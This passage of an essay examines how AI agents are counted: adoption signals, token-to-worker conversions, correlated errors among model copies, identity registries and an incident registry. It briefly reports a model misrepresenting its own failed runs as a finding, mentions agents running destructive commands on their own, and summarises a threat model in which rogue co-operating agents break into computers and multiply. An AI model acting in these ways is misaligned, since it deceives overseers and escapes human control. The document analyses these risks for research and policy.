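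The method works better for things that last, such as OpenClaw installations. Two scanning companies could compare their lists and estimate how many exposed installations both had missed. The estimate would not cover installations behind firewalls, which cannot appear on either list. It would probably be too low if both companies scanned the same port, because they would tend to find the same installations.

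### Downloads and stars

People without access to records often use public signs of popularity, such as downloads or the stars that programmers give to projects they like on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenClaw had over 100,000 stars by early February, according to Cruz. Stars don't measure how many people run the software, since someone can star a project without installing it. Downloads are also a poor guide to the number of agents, because an automated test may download the same package hundreds of times a day, and a company may download it once and run thousands of instances.

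Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *AgentPulse*, combine 18 public signals to score 50 agent products. One part of the score measures adoption:

adoption = 0.40 × stars + 0.35 × downloads + 0.25 × editor installs

Editor installs are copies that programmers have added to the code editor VS Code. Each quantity is on a logarithmic scale, so going from 1,000 stars to 10,000 adds about as much to a score as going from 10,000 to 100,000. This stops a few very popular products from dominating the scores, but the scores therefore aren't proportional to the number of users.

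To test the method, Gao and colleagues scored the 35 products that had public code repositories, using only benchmark results and the tone of online discussion. They then correlated the resulting ranking with the rankings on three public measures they had left out of the score. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly, and 0 would mean they had no consistent relationship.

| Compared with | Correlation |
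|---|---|
| GitHub stars | 0.52 |
| Questions on the programming site Stack Overflow | 0.49 |
| VS Code installs | 0.44 |

These correlations are moderate, and the one for installs is weaker evidence because only 11 of the 35 products had any installs. Products with good benchmark results and favourable discussion also tend to attract attention from programmers. But the test didn't include a true count of users, installations or running instances, so it can't show whether any of the signals tracks the number of agents.

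The scores also miss products that don't leave public traces. OpenAI's Codex and Cognition's Devin, two well-known coding agents, both get zero for adoption. Gao and colleagues treat this as a limit on what they can measure and describe AgentPulse as a method rather than a definitive ranking. Public signals may show whether interest in one open project is growing, but they can't be added up to give a total for all agents.

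### Logs, counting rules and fees

Independent auditors could check a company's count without making its records public or inspecting every agent. Suppose an auditor had drawn 200 of Moltbook's 1.5 million accounts at random and found that 24 had posted. The estimated share of active accounts would have been 12%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, which is enough to show that most accounts were inactive. To find out whether an AI was behind each active account, the auditor would also need evidence such as records of requests to a model.

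Publishing the counting rules would cost less than an audit and would help even without one. A company could state what counts as one agent, when it removes an old one, and how it treats copies and failed tasks. Outsiders could then tell whether a total had risen because of new agents or new rules. They still couldn't confirm from the rules alone that the company had followed them, and a clear rule that counts every free account would still have given Moltbook a total of 1.5 million agents.

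Making registration harder deals with padding more directly. Wiz suggests limiting the rate of sign-ups or checking identity, and a fee could have a similar effect. At half a cent per account, registering a million agents would cost $5,000, which someone seeking publicity might pay. A $1 fee would raise the total to $1 million, but an owner with one assistant would hardly notice the charge.

The right fee depends on what is counted. The bug-fixing firm starts 242 instances a day, so a $1 fee for each would cost it about $88,000 a year, and it would probably rewrite its software to start fewer. A $1 fee for its single agent definition wouldn't change how the firm works. A fee could therefore help discourage false entries in a list of definitions or long-lasting accounts, but checking a count of instances would still require access to the operator's logs.

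## Whether a thousand copies amount to a thousand agents or workers

The bug-fixing firm starts 200 sub-agents a day, all with the same weights and instructions. Five copies can search five folders in parallel, so an investor may be right to assume that 200 agents do twice the work of 100. But if an engineer asks five copies to check one repair, they can all overlook the same mistake, so their agreement may not amount to five separate opinions.

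Each employee does roughly one person's work and has their own judgement, so a headcount is usually a fair guide to both the amount of work and the number of independent judgements. A count of model copies is a less reliable guide to either, because copies have no standard working pace and learned everything they know from the same training.

### From tokens to workers

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many human workers OpenAI's hardware could stand in for on tasks that AI could already do. Epoch AI called the calculation speculative, and its figures for GPT-5 are now out of date. The estimate still shows how much a count of "digital workers" depends on how hardware is converted into workers.

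Epoch AI first estimated OpenAI's daily tokens in two ways. One started with OpenAI's computing power for running models, which equaled about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips, enough for roughly 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gave something like 10 to 100 trillion tokens. The other started with 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, or 16 trillion tokens, and added a quarter for API requests to reach 20 trillion. Combining the two gave a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day.

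Epoch AI then estimated how many tokens a person "processes" in a working day. It assumed that people think at about 380 words per minute, which comes to 182,000 words, or about 240,000 tokens, in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

That division treats a token of human thought as equal to a token from GPT-5. To avoid this assumption, Epoch AI also used software tasks from METR, which evaluates AI models and records how long the same tasks take people. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that took a person an hour, so an eight-hour working day would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens.

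| Assumed requirement for one worker | Workers that OpenAI could run |
|---|---|
| 240,000 tokens a day, from the speed of thought | about 80 million |
| 800,000 tokens a day, from METR's tasks | about 24 million |
| 8 million tokens a day, from METR's tasks | about 2.4 million |
| 10¹⁵ operations per second, from the human brain | about 100,000 |

Epoch AI combined the two token methods and got a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, a roughly 750-fold range.

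The last row uses an older method that Epoch AI included for comparison. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ in a day, and 10²⁵ divided by that is about 116,000, which Epoch AI rounded to 100,000. Epoch AI described this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only 70 times 100,000. The other figures in the table don't give 500 either: 24 million is 240 times as large, and 80 million is 800 times.

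The brain method also assumes that the simulated brain runs all day, while the token methods assume an eight-hour day. If each brain needed computing power for only eight hours a day, the same hardware could run about 350,000 simulated brains, and the median would be only 20 times as large.

None of these workers corresponds to an instance. If GPT-5 had learned to do METR's tasks with half the tokens, the number of workers by that method would have doubled without OpenAI starting any more agents. The number of tokens that counts as one worker also varies between jobs. Epoch AI pointed out that GPT-5 could translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would use in thought. A translation agency would therefore get more workers from the same chips than a software company. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of nearly 2 billion agents converts them to workers by comparing hours rather than tokens,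 so the difference between 7 million workers and billions isn't a growth rate.

### Work that a person has to repair

Epoch AI's estimate covered only tasks that AI could do. On 23 October 2026, it published a test of how many of its own staff's tasks AI could do (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The test included 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Six models each received a workspace, a Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would. They had one attempt at each task and no human help.

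Staff then graded the work against the standards they apply to each other. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's index of general capabilities.

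A score of 65% doesn't make an agent 0.65 of an employee. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or returned all of that work if a person had submitted it. Suppose a thousand agents each draft a research report overnight, and a person needs an hour to find and fix the mistakes in each. The repairs would take 1,000 hours, or a 40-hour week for 25 people. An organisation with five people to spare could use only 200 of the reports that week, even if it ran more agents.

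A thousand copies can come closer to matching a thousand workers once the model does a task reliably. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. For charts like these, a thousand copies could do nearly as much as a thousand people. A small improvement in a model can therefore raise the number of workers that a group of agents replaces from almost none to almost all, and that number can differ between tasks in the same job.

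These tests covered a few tasks at one research organisation, and the models couldn't ask for feedback the way a new employee could. A company that let agents revise their work, or didn't need such polished reports, might accept much more of it.

### When the agents share one job

Even agents that do acceptable work may not finish a job a thousand times faster when there are a thousand of them, because some steps have to wait for others. Computer engineers describe this with Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up from dividing a program among several processors. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adapts it to agents by adding a term for the effort they lose in coordinating:

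speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − F) + F ÷ (N × E))

Here F is the share of the work that agents can do in parallel, N is the number of agents, and E is their efficiency, which is 1 if they lose nothing in coordination. Suppose a job would take one agent 100 hours, and 95 of those hours can be split up. A thousand agents that coordinated perfectly would finish that part in about six minutes, but the rest would still take five hours. The whole job would be 19.6 times faster than with one agent. If coordination wasted half of the agents' effort, it would still be 19.3 times faster.

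With only ten agents, the same waste would cut the speed-up from 6.9 to 4.2. Coordination therefore matters less for the large team, and the five hours that nobody can split matter more. This assumes that E stays the same as the team grows, which is doubtful. The paper offers its results as order-of-magnitude guides, not predictions.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) ran the same collaborative exercise with 10 agents and then with 20. Most models completed more tasks in total with 20 agents, but the study's measure of efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini. This was apparently because the agents struggled to handle each other's requests and submit finished work in time. Both versions lasted 20 rounds, so larger teams might lose less efficiency if they had more time to organise themselves.

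### A thousand opinions

When several agents answer the same question, the value of their agreement depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Survey statisticians have a similar problem. Ten people from one household tell a pollster less about a country than ten strangers do, because the members of a household tend to think alike. The statistician Leslie Kish's correction for this, from 1965, gives the effective number, which is how many fully independent sources would be as informative as the actual group:

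effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of agents and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, knowing one agent's error doesn't help predict another's, and if ρ is 1, the agents always err together.

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average would differ from one sample to the next. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance by n. If each pair of estimates has a positive correlation ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so the average is only as precise as one from fewer independent estimates. For 1,000 agents with ρ = 0.3, the factor is 1 + 999 × 0.3 = 300.7, so their average is as precise as one from 1,000 ÷ 300.7, or about 3.3, independent agents.

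| Correlation ρ | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.65 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

At a correlation of ρ, the effective number levels off near 1 ÷ ρ as the group grows. If the correlation is 0.3, going from 100 agents to 1,000 adds almost nothing. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in a small test, reduces the effective number of a thousand agents by more than 90%.

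A majority vote is much less reliable when the agents' answers are correlated. Suppose each agent has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The majority of a thousand independent agents would almost certainly be right, while the majority of three would be right about 65% of the time. A thousand agents whose answers have a correlation of 0.3 would probably do only about as well as three independent ones. Someone who saw 600 of these correlated agents agree might be far too confident in the answer.

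The formula assumes that every pair of agents is equally correlated, which is unlikely if the group combines several models. Also, ρ measures the correlation between agents' errors, not how often they agree. If agents always agree because they are always right, making them more independent would not improve their accuracy.

### How often models make the same mistakes

The largest direct measurement compares different models, which one would expect to be more independent than copies of the same model. For *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took answers from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. The one hosted by the model-sharing site Hugging Face had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford University's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions.

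For each pair of models, the researchers looked only at questions both got wrong and checked how often the wrong answers matched. This avoids counting two good models as similar just because both were right. On Helm, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

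Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The researchers' regression for Helm predicts that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. If that pattern has continued, today's best models may be less independent of each other than the weaker models in this study.

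These percentages can't be used as ρ in Kish's formula because they measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong on the same question.

A third dataset does provide a correlation. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions in 1,800 pairs, and compared the ratings with human ones for 450 of those pairs. The models' differences from the human ratings correlated with one another at about 0.65. At that correlation, Kish's formula gives an effective number of about 1.5 models. The true number is probably higher, because the same human ratings are subtracted from every model's. If a person rated one résumé too harshly, all 20 models would appear to err in the same direction.

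Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm picked a model at random to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, 20 firms would have left only 0.3% of applicants without an interview (0.75²⁰). With the models' rankings, they left out about 20%. By this measure, the 20 firms gave applicants only about as many chances as five or six firms with unrelated rankings would have. Some of the overlap is reasonable, because firms filling the same job should often prefer the same people.

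Shared mistakes also weaken the common practice of using one model to check another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models' tests. Models less accurate than the marker got scores that were too high, because their wrong answers counted as correct whenever the marker had made the same mistake. Adding more checkers that make the same mistakes wouldn't fix this.

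### Thirty agents on the same question

Researchers can also measure the effective number in teams of agents that work on a question together. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested teams of 1 to 30 agents on 724 hard multiple-choice questions, 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, and 1,017 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They ran the main experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and repeated parts of them with other models. The paper is named after Maximilien Ringelmann, who found that people pulling on a rope each pull less hard as the group grows.

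Each agent first answered alone and then revised its answer twice. In the debate version, each agent saw the others' answers before revising. In a second version, each agent saw only its own earlier answer. In a third, it saw answers to unrelated questions, which made the prompt equally long but added no useful information.

The researchers measured the effective number by how widely the team's final answers were spread. If all 30 agents give the same answer, the team counts as one. If half give one answer and half another, it counts as two.

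| Questions | Most effective agents that a debating team can reach |
|---|---|
| Hard multiple choice | about 1.2 |
| Graduate-level science | about 1.2 |
| Mathematics | about 1.8 |

On the mathematics problems, teams of 30 agents that didn't see each other's answers had an effective number of about 6. Seeing the answers made agents converge, so debating teams had less variety. Revising an answer without seeing anyone else's raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and accuracy with debate differed from that by at most 3 points.

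The six effective agents are less useful than they sound, because a team can give many different wrong answers to a problem with a numerical answer and still fail on the same problems. When the researchers measured whether agents were right or wrong on the same questions, the effective number levelled off on the mathematics problems as well, with or without debate.

Running copies separately doesn't make them independent. Bertalanič and Fortuna write that separate samples have zero correlation "by construction", but their own agents agreed almost completely on the hard multiple-choice questions before they communicated, with a measured correlation of about 0.97. Both can be true because the random choices made while producing one answer don't affect the next, but every copy starts with the same knowledge and the same gaps in it. Keeping agents apart therefore can't remove mistakes they had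 from the start.

Only teams that mixed different models, in this case equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents, exceeded the ceiling. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) similarly found that accuracy rose with the first few identical agents but that the gain from each additional one soon fell towards zero. It proposes counting "effective channels", the distinct lines of reasoning in a team's output, instead of agents. Both experiments relied mainly on small models. Since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors, mixing the strongest current models might help less.

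A company can estimate the ceiling without building a large team. Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted their formula to teams of up to five agents and predicted the results for teams of up to 30 with an average error of at most 12%. They didn't test a thousand agents, so applying the formula to groups of that size would be a guess.

### When copies do add up

Correlated errors matter much less when each agent has its own task. If the bug-fixing firm gives each of 40 instances a different bug report, the second instance's work is worth as much as the first's, even if both reason identically. If all 40 are prone to the same kind of mistake, the firm gets more bad repairs, but the good ones still add up, so the effective number would be a poor measure of that day's output.

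The same sub-agents can have two valid counts, depending on their task. Five sub-agents that search five parts of the code do five searches. If all five instead reviewed one repair, and their errors had a correlation of 0.3, they would be equivalent to about 2.3 independent reviewers.

Repeated attempts at one problem can also help if the firm can reliably recognise success, for example with a test that fails until a bug is fixed. Suppose each attempt has an independent 5% chance of fixing a particular bug. Twenty attempts would all fail 36% of the time, and 100 attempts would all fail only 0.6% of the time. Each attempt, including the hundredth, cuts the remaining chance of failure by the same proportion. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) found nearly this pattern on a programming problem, where the logarithm of the failure rate fell almost linearly as the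 budget rose. More attempts don't help if the model has no chance of fixing the bug.

The same study found that an agent's cost rose roughly with the square of the number of requests it made to the model. At that rate, one run of 100 requests costs about as much as 100 separate runs of 10 requests. Replacing the long run with the short ones might be a sensible way to solve the problem, but a firm that did so would have a hundred times as many agents while spending about the same amount on AI.

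Cost and load do not depend on whether agents think alike. A thousand instances with identical opinions still need memory for a thousand contexts, and the customer still pays for all their tokens. If each instance sends a search request to a website, the website has to answer a thousand requests.

Similarity between agents can make their load harder to handle. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 10% chance of contacting a backup server in a given minute. The average is 100 requests a minute, and if the agents act independently, the number will rarely go above 130. If their decisions have a correlation of 0.3, the average is still 100, but the standard deviation rises from about 9 to about 164, so in some minutes the server will receive several hundred requests. An operator who planned for 3.3 agents because of this correlation would have far too little capacity, and one who planned for 130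 requests would also sometimes run out.

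## Which unit registries and threshold rules can use

An engineer can count agents one way to plan a server's load and another way to judge how far to trust their advice, but a registry or a law usually has to apply one unit to everybody. A registry's operator must decide what gets an entry, when the entry ends, and how much an agent can change before it needs a new entry. A threshold rule imposes duties once a measured quantity passes a set level, so it also needs a unit whose count companies can't reduce just by rearranging their software.

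### One entry for each product

Researchers compile the AI Agent Index from public information, so nobody has to apply for an entry. The first edition covered 67 systems as of 31 December 2024, according to the index's *Further Details* for that year. Each named system had one entry covering all its releases and configurations. For example, a hypothetical "HelpfulAgent1.1" and "HelpfulAgent1.2" would share an entry, as would a version of HelpfulAgent running on Claude and one running on GPT-4o.

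The 2025 edition has only 30 systems because the researchers chose to describe fewer systems in more depth and rewrote the criteria, so the smaller count doesn't show that the number of agents fell. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* for 2025 explains that they began with 95 candidates and kept those that passed tests of agency, impact and practicality. A system had to make at least three tool calls on its own and be able to change things outside itself. It also had to be publicly available, work off the shelf and not be limited to one field.

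The impact test required only one sign of importance. A system could pass if it had 10,000 searches or 20,000 GitHub stars, or if its developer was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to a group such as the Frontier Model Forum. Two identical agents could therefore get different results because of who developed them.

Entries can also cover very different amounts of software. The AI Agent Index lists five OpenAI products separately, including ChatGPT, ChatGPT Agent and Codex. It has a single entry for Microsoft's Copilot agents, although Microsoft's customers have used its tools to make millions of agents. If OpenAI merged Codex into ChatGPT, the index would lose an entry even though the number of agents at work stayed the same.

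A product is still a sensible unit for the index, which compares what developers disclose. The researchers looked for 45 items of information about each system, 1,350 in all, and found nothing public for 227 of those 1,350 items. Listing every running copy of ChatGPT would have repeated the same answers millions of times. But the index can't show how many people use a product, and it leaves out systems that companies build for themselves, such as the bug-fixing firm's.

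### One entry for each instance, or for each deployment

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers for instances, such as one particular chat session with Claude 3. The paper compares an instance's ID to that of a particular Boeing 747, which identifies one aircraft but can also lead to information about others of the same class, such as a known fault. Someone who receives a message from an agent could look up the agent's ID before deciding whether to interact with it.

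An aircraft stays in service for decades, though, while the bug-fixing firm's instances last 12 minutes. A registry of instances would gain about 88,000 entries a year from this one firm, nearly all of them for agents that no longer exist. Like a flight log, it would be useful after an accident but a poor guide to how many agents the firm has today. It would also miss any instance whose operator never gave it an ID.

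Chan and co-authors propose IDs for only some systems. They think IDs are most justified where a system could have a large effect, for example by making financial transactions or contacting real people. A follow-up paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), leaves several questions open, including where to require IDs, when an ID should reveal the user, and whether anyone should keep a registry of certain IDs.

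*InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that deal with one another, uses a longer-lasting unit. It derives an agent's identifier from the developer, code package and deployment context. The bug-fixing firm has one developer, one package and three deployments, so it would have three identifiers however many instances it ran. But if the identifier depends on the exact code version, each update would produce three new ones.

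In *InterSAGE*, a central registry signs a card that combines an agent's identifier with a cryptographic key and a list of everything the agent may ever be allowed to do. A reader of the registry could see that an agent has permission to make payments, but not how many copies of it are making them.

Neither approach prevents one person from obtaining many identities, as happened with Moltbook's free accounts. Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, blames such fake identities on the lack of any link to hardware and proposes tying each identity to a physical device. This would make bulk registration more expensive, because each new identity would need some hardware. But one rack can serve hundreds of conversations, so the number of devices could differ greatly from the number of agents.

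### China's identity codes and filing rules

China has the most developed official scheme. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that three government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued guidelines on AI agents on 8 May 2026. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, regulators are to decide where agents may operate in "sensitive sectors and key industries", and to apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls there. For entertainment and office work, the guidelines rely mainly on self-assessment, reporting, and rules set by platforms and industry groups. They don't require companies to file every agent with the state.

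The guidelines don't define what counts as one filing. A hospital that used the same diagnostic agent in 12 departments might have to file once or 12 times, depending on the health regulator's rules. In November the Cyberspace Administration opened a single website for filing generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis (AI-made media) and blockchain services. Its notice adds "other new technologies" to that list but doesn't name agents. A company whose agent counts as a generative AI service might already have to file there, presumably with one entry for the service rather than one for each copy.

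On registration, the guidelines only tell officials to explore platforms where agents could have digital identities and declare their abilities. GB/Z 185-2026, a set of seven national standards, offers voluntary guidance on how this could work. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"!* (2026) describes how a registration provider verifies an agent, opens an account for it and issues an identity code that belongs to "one single agent". The provider can later update, suspend, reactivate or revoke the registration.

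These rules define the end of an entry more clearly than most vendors' inventories do, because revocation is a definite event. They are less clear about the beginning. The ministry lists what agents can do, such as perceive, remember and decide, but doesn't explain when two agents count as the same one, so a fork could keep its parent's code or need its own. Updates could also replace an agent's model, instructions and tools one at a time until nothing remained of the agent the provider verified.

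Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, raised a similar problem at a conference in Wuzhen in November. He said that agents, unlike ordinary apps, learn and keep changing, and can call on other agents, which makes it hard to supervise them or assign responsibility. Science and Technology Daily's *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过”* (2026) reports his remarks and the launch of a platform for registering agents and looking up their identities.

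So far the codes cover few agents. Officials issued just over 2,000 in July, according to 央视新闻's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). That would be about 0.04% of the 4.95 million active agents IDC estimates for China in 2026, if both figures refer to the same kind of thing. The number of codes has probably grown since. Securities Times reported that in October a state research institute began a trial of its own identity network and invited companies, universities and developers to apply.

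The table applies each scheme to the bug-fixing firm:

| Scheme | What one entry stands for | Entries for the firm | What the entries don't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Index | a public product | 0 | in-house agents, number of users |
| Chan's IDs | an instance | up to 242 a day | instances without an ID |
| *InterSAGE* | one developer's code in one deployment | 3 | how many copies are running |
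| China's identity codes | "one single agent" | probably 1 or 3 | unregistered agents, number of copies |

I think the deployment is the best of these units for a permanent registry. It lasts long enough to be reviewed, and it shows where an agent works and what it is allowed to do there, which a product name doesn't. A registry of deployments would still need instance logs so that investigators could trace an entry to the run that caused a problem.

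### Harm per agent needs a denominator

Regulators may want a registry partly to learn how often agents cause harm. To calculate that rate, they need both the number of harms and the amount of activity that produced them. Suppose the bug-fixing firm has one accident in a year, when an instance deletes a customer's data. The firm had one agent definition, handled 14,600 bug reports and started about 88,000 instances that year, so its rate is one accident per agent definition, per 14,600 bug reports or per 88,000 instances.

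If the firm stopped using sub-agents, it would start only about 15,300 instances a year. A single accident would then produce a rate per instance nearly six times as high, although the customer had lost the same data and the firm had fixed the same bugs. The rate per bug report would stay the same, so it is the better measure here. For other harms, a different denominator might be better, such as the number of payments an agent makes.

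*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) provides a possible numerator, with 487 records of publicly disclosed events from 2022 to early September 2026. The researchers found 602 candidates by searching 17 types of source, then merged 115 duplicates so that several articles about one event wouldn't be counted separately.

A single record can cover a very small or a very large event. In one record, an attacker's code ran on the machines of 16 people who hadn't agreed to it. Another concerns software with more than 30,000 genuine downloads. Each counts once, so the number of records isn't the number of victims.

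The records also mix harm with demonstrations that harm was possible. Only 184 of the 487, or 38%, describe a real party suffering a real consequence. The share depends almost entirely on how the event became public:

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported by a researcher or vendor | 199 | 2 |
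| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

If security researchers reported another 200 vulnerabilities next year, the share of records with real harm would fall, even if agents did more damage than before. Of the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, 75 come from a single website about AI security, and none of those 75 involves real harm. Excluding them raises the share of records with real harm in this group from 24% to 31%.

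Among the same 336 records, real harm occurred in 8% of those about simple assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems, but most of this gap comes from the mix of sources. Vulnerability reports and research demonstrations, which seldom involve real harm, make up 76 of the 83 records about assistants and 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous systems. Among records of attacks and failures in actual use, harm occurred in 6 of 7 about assistants (86%) and 30 of 33 about fully autonomous systems (91%). Seven records are too few to show that the risks are equal.

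Dividing the 81 harmful records in this group by IDC's 28.6 million active agents wouldn't give a failure rate either. The records cover only disclosed events over nearly five years, while IDC's figure is a daily estimate for one year and covers only businesses. Kumar and colleagues warn against using any of their counts to estimate how common failures are or to rank vendors. In such a ranking, a vendor that publishes its mistakes would look worse than one that hides them.

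Even without a denominator, the registry shows which kinds of failure have happened. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a security test for agents whose 1,054 cases all involve an attacker who hides instructions in something the agent reads. The registry has 92 failures that involved no attacker, such as agents running destructive commands on their own, so a company that relied on InjecAgent alone would leave a known type of accident untested. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, so it has an interest in such gaps, but this one is easy to confirm from the test's design.

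### When the number of copies changes the danger

Most rules for advanced AI apply to individual models. A capability threshold, for example, applies once a model passes a test of what it can do, such as breaking into a computer network. This works if the danger from a thousand copies is a thousand times the danger from one. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, argue that a large group of co-operating agents could keep increasing its own numbers even if a small group of the same agents couldn't.

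One definition is meant for agents that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, gain access to other people's computers and start more agents there. It counts each active AI system that can help add more systems. A controller and its sub-agents count as one unit when they act as one system. Copying a model's weights or taking over a machine doesn't raise the count until another active system is running. This is stricter than most definitions of an instance, and it excludes idle copies because they can't contribute to growth.

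In the simplest version of the model, every unit works alone. During each period, it has a probability q of succeeding in an attempt to add units, and a success adds κ (kappa) units on average. Meanwhile the population loses a fraction μ (mu) of its members, for instance because somebody detects them or their computing budget runs out. With N units, the average change is:

change per period = N × (κq − μ)

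Whether the population grows depends only on the part in brackets. If κq is smaller than μ, a million units decline at the same percentage rate as ten. A test on a few agents would therefore show whether a population of any size could grow.

Co-operation changes this. Crawley and Tanaka now let all the units work on one shared attempt, whose probability of success, p(N), rises with the number of units:

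change per period = N × (κp(N) − μ)

The population grows once p(N) exceeds μ ÷ κ. To work out how p(N) rises, they treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each further step into the tree multiplies the number of paths, so it takes many more agents to search one level deeper. They assume that every extra level removes the same proportion of the remaining chance of failure. This gives:

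p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N ÷ N₀)^(−β)

Here N₀ is the size of a group that somebody has tested and p₀ is its probability of success. The exponent β (beta) measures how much the group gains from co-operation. Setting p(N) equal to μ ÷ κ and solving for N gives the critical size:

critical size = N₀ × ((1 − p₀) ÷ (1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a 10% chance of success, but growth requires 20%. They set β at 0.035, so doubling the group removes only about 2.4% of the chance of failure. The critical size is 16 × (0.9 ÷ 0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents.

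The example fixes only the ratio μ ÷ κ. If we suppose that the group loses 20% of its members each period, and that a success adds one new unit for every existing one, the averages are:

| Units | Chance of success | Average number added | Average number lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 463 | 20% | 93 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 22% | 221 | 200 |

The agents are equally capable in every row. A laboratory that tested only 16 of them would see the group shrink, and might wrongly conclude that a group of a thousand would shrink too. Ecologists call this pattern a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone.

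None of these numbers is a measurement, and the critical size is extremely sensitive to β, which nobody has measured for this kind of task. The critical size would be about 86 agents if β were 0.07 instead of 0.035, and about 13,400 if β were 0.0175. A legislator therefore couldn't use 463, or any other number from this paper, as a legal threshold.

The model also assumes that a thousand agents do a thousand times as much useful searching as one. Copies of one model often make the same mistakes, so they might explore the same branches and gain much less. Crawley and Tanaka allow for weaker gains by lowering β and consider communication bottlenecks in an appendix. They also assume that a large group is no easier to detect than a small one, although thousands of agents breaking into computers would probably attract attention. If the losses rose quickly enough with size, there might be no critical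 size.

Another assumption, at least as important, is that a single success adds units in proportion to the population, so a group of 1,000 gains ten times as many as a group of 100. This makes sense if the success is something every agent can use, such as a flaw in widely used software. But if it yields one stolen account that can pay for 50 more agents, the average number added can never exceed 50 per period, while losses grow with N. At a 20% loss rate, the population could then never settle above 250.

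Growth on average also doesn't mean that a particular group will grow. With 1,000 units in the table's example, the shared attempt leaves 800 units when it fails, which happens 78% of the time, and 1,800 when it succeeds. A few failures in a row would take the group below the critical size.

Even so, the argument shows a gap in testing. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, but its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks go up to only 16. Crawley and Tanaka want laboratories to increase the number of agents gradually in controlled conditions, measure how their abilities change, and repeat the estimate for every new generation of models. Such a rule would have to count agents that run at the same time and can work together, so a list of definitions or products would be of no use.

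### What the law counts now

The main laws in force count the computation used to train a model rather than the number of agents deployed. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The training total is the same whether the developer runs ten copies of the model or ten million.

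The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below that level. Annex XIII of the Act lists the factors it should consider, including the number of parameters, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Two of the factors measure reach. The first is the number of registered business users in the EU, and a model made available to at least 10,000 of them is presumed to have a high impact on the EU's market. Each business user counts once, whether it has one agent or 500,000. The second is the number of registered end users, for which the Annex sets no threshold.

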